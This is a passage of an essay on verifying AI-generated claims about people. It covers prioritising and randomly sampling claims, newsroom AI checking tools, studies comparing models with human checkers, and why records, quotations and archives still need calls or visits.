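If the fraud conviction has a 5% chance of being false, a harm of 100 on some agreed scale, and a 90% chance of being settled by a two-hour check, its priority is 2.25. The claim about her Russian might have a 20% chance of being false, a harm of 1, and a 5% chance of being settled in the same time, which gives 0.005. The inputs are guesses, but together they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred to change the order.

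Central claims also need human attention because models seem to check them less accurately. Niwa and colleagues separated claims that directly answered a question from claims that only added background. All six models they tested were less accurate on the direct answers, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. The questions weren't about biography, but if the same pattern holds there, a model's average accuracy will overstate how well it checks the central claims.

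Selection rules miss errors too. A false claim that names a real agency and gives precise figures looks worth checking and can take hours of work, while an error in a dull sentence about someone's schooling goes unchecked. The results of checks chosen this way also don't measure a model's overall error rate.

A checker can fix the second problem by choosing the remaining claims at random and recording the chance each had of being chosen. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 claims concern crimes. The checker examines all of these and finds 50 false, then examines a random one in 100 of the others and finds 20 false. Each of those 20 represents 100 claims, so the estimate is 50 + 2,000 = 2,050 false claims, or about 2%. The random sample also shows what kinds of error the rules miss.

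### Newsrooms that use AI to check

The German magazine Der Spiegel has one of the largest checking departments in the world but still can't check every article it publishes, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. (The department's head told Digiday that a 2008 University of Hamburg study counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue.) The magazine therefore built a prototype to do the first pass. A model extracts names, dates, places and other factual statements from an article. AI agents check these against the model's own knowledge and the web, and the tool gives each statement a confidence score. Human checkers then investigate the statements with low scores.

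This directs people to the statements with low scores, but they may never see an error that scored high. Regularly checking a random sample of the high-scoring statements would show how often such errors occur.

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI works on more than 200 stories a day and a human still checks every one. The article's summary adds that "the check is cheap for whoever did the work," which is a good argument for having reporters check AI output about their own stories. It applies less well when someone asks a chatbot about a stranger, because no person did the work and the reader has to check the answer from scratch.

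Research presented in the European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* found that fact-checkers already use AI in every phase of their work, from monitoring to distribution, though they deliberately keep it out of some tasks. Ordinary newsrooms seem slower to adopt it. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, notes that they have adopted tools for verifying data only to a limited extent.

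Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, left an AI agent to check 82 photographs from X overnight. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition did not come out until June 2005.

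Few people would have thought of the Xbox detail, but Caulfield doesn't say how many mistakes the agent made and says its work still needs human validation. Many of the 82 checks also drew on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar pictures, but no earlier fact-check exists for a new false story about a private person.

Few studies have measured models against human checkers, and their results conflict. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict how the American site PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims, using its six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire." The models struggled, although selected evidence helped. The test is harsh because two good checkers might well disagree about which of two neighbouring ratings a claim deserves.

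AI does better in Community Notes, where volunteers add corrections to misleading social media posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites early evidence that AI systems already outperform the average human note-writer. But this compares AI with volunteers rather than with professionals who can phone sources, and people still rate the model's drafts in the system the paper studies.

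Some sites use no human checkers. The blog aphyr describes one called Factually, which runs up to three searches on a user's question, gives the top nine pages to a model and publishes the result as a fact-check. The blog calls this label a "category error" because a checker is supposed to investigate until the facts are clear. Nine pages are unlikely to settle whether a private person has a criminal record, though they may be enough to confirm a president's birthday.

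Grokipedia, a reference work, has the same weakness. In another post, Caulfield cites the researcher Renée DiResta, who complained that Grokipedia repeated easily debunked claims about her work. The claims seem to have come from material that politicians entered into congressional proceedings. An official transcript can prove that somebody made an accusation, but not that it was true. An editor who had phoned DiResta would at least have heard her side.

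### What still needs a call or a visit

A checker at WIRED concluded that very little of what humanity knows is on the internet, and so is not very worried about losing the job to AI. That is surely truer of private lives than of most subjects. Huang and colleagues found that some of their models' false articles cited real institutions and agencies for claims that the checking agent could not settle without experts or unpublished data.

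If no recording or published text contains a quotation, only the speaker, another witness or the writer's notes can help verify it. Checking an accusation of crime often requires a call to a court or police records office to find the file and make sure it concerns the right person. Checking a claim about a grandparent's regiment may require visiting a military archive or asking someone who works there.

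AI can speed up this work by listing the offices that might hold a file, drafting the requests and reading what comes back. But it can't make an office search properly. The police in Granville, for example, found Frey's mugshot only on the second attempt.
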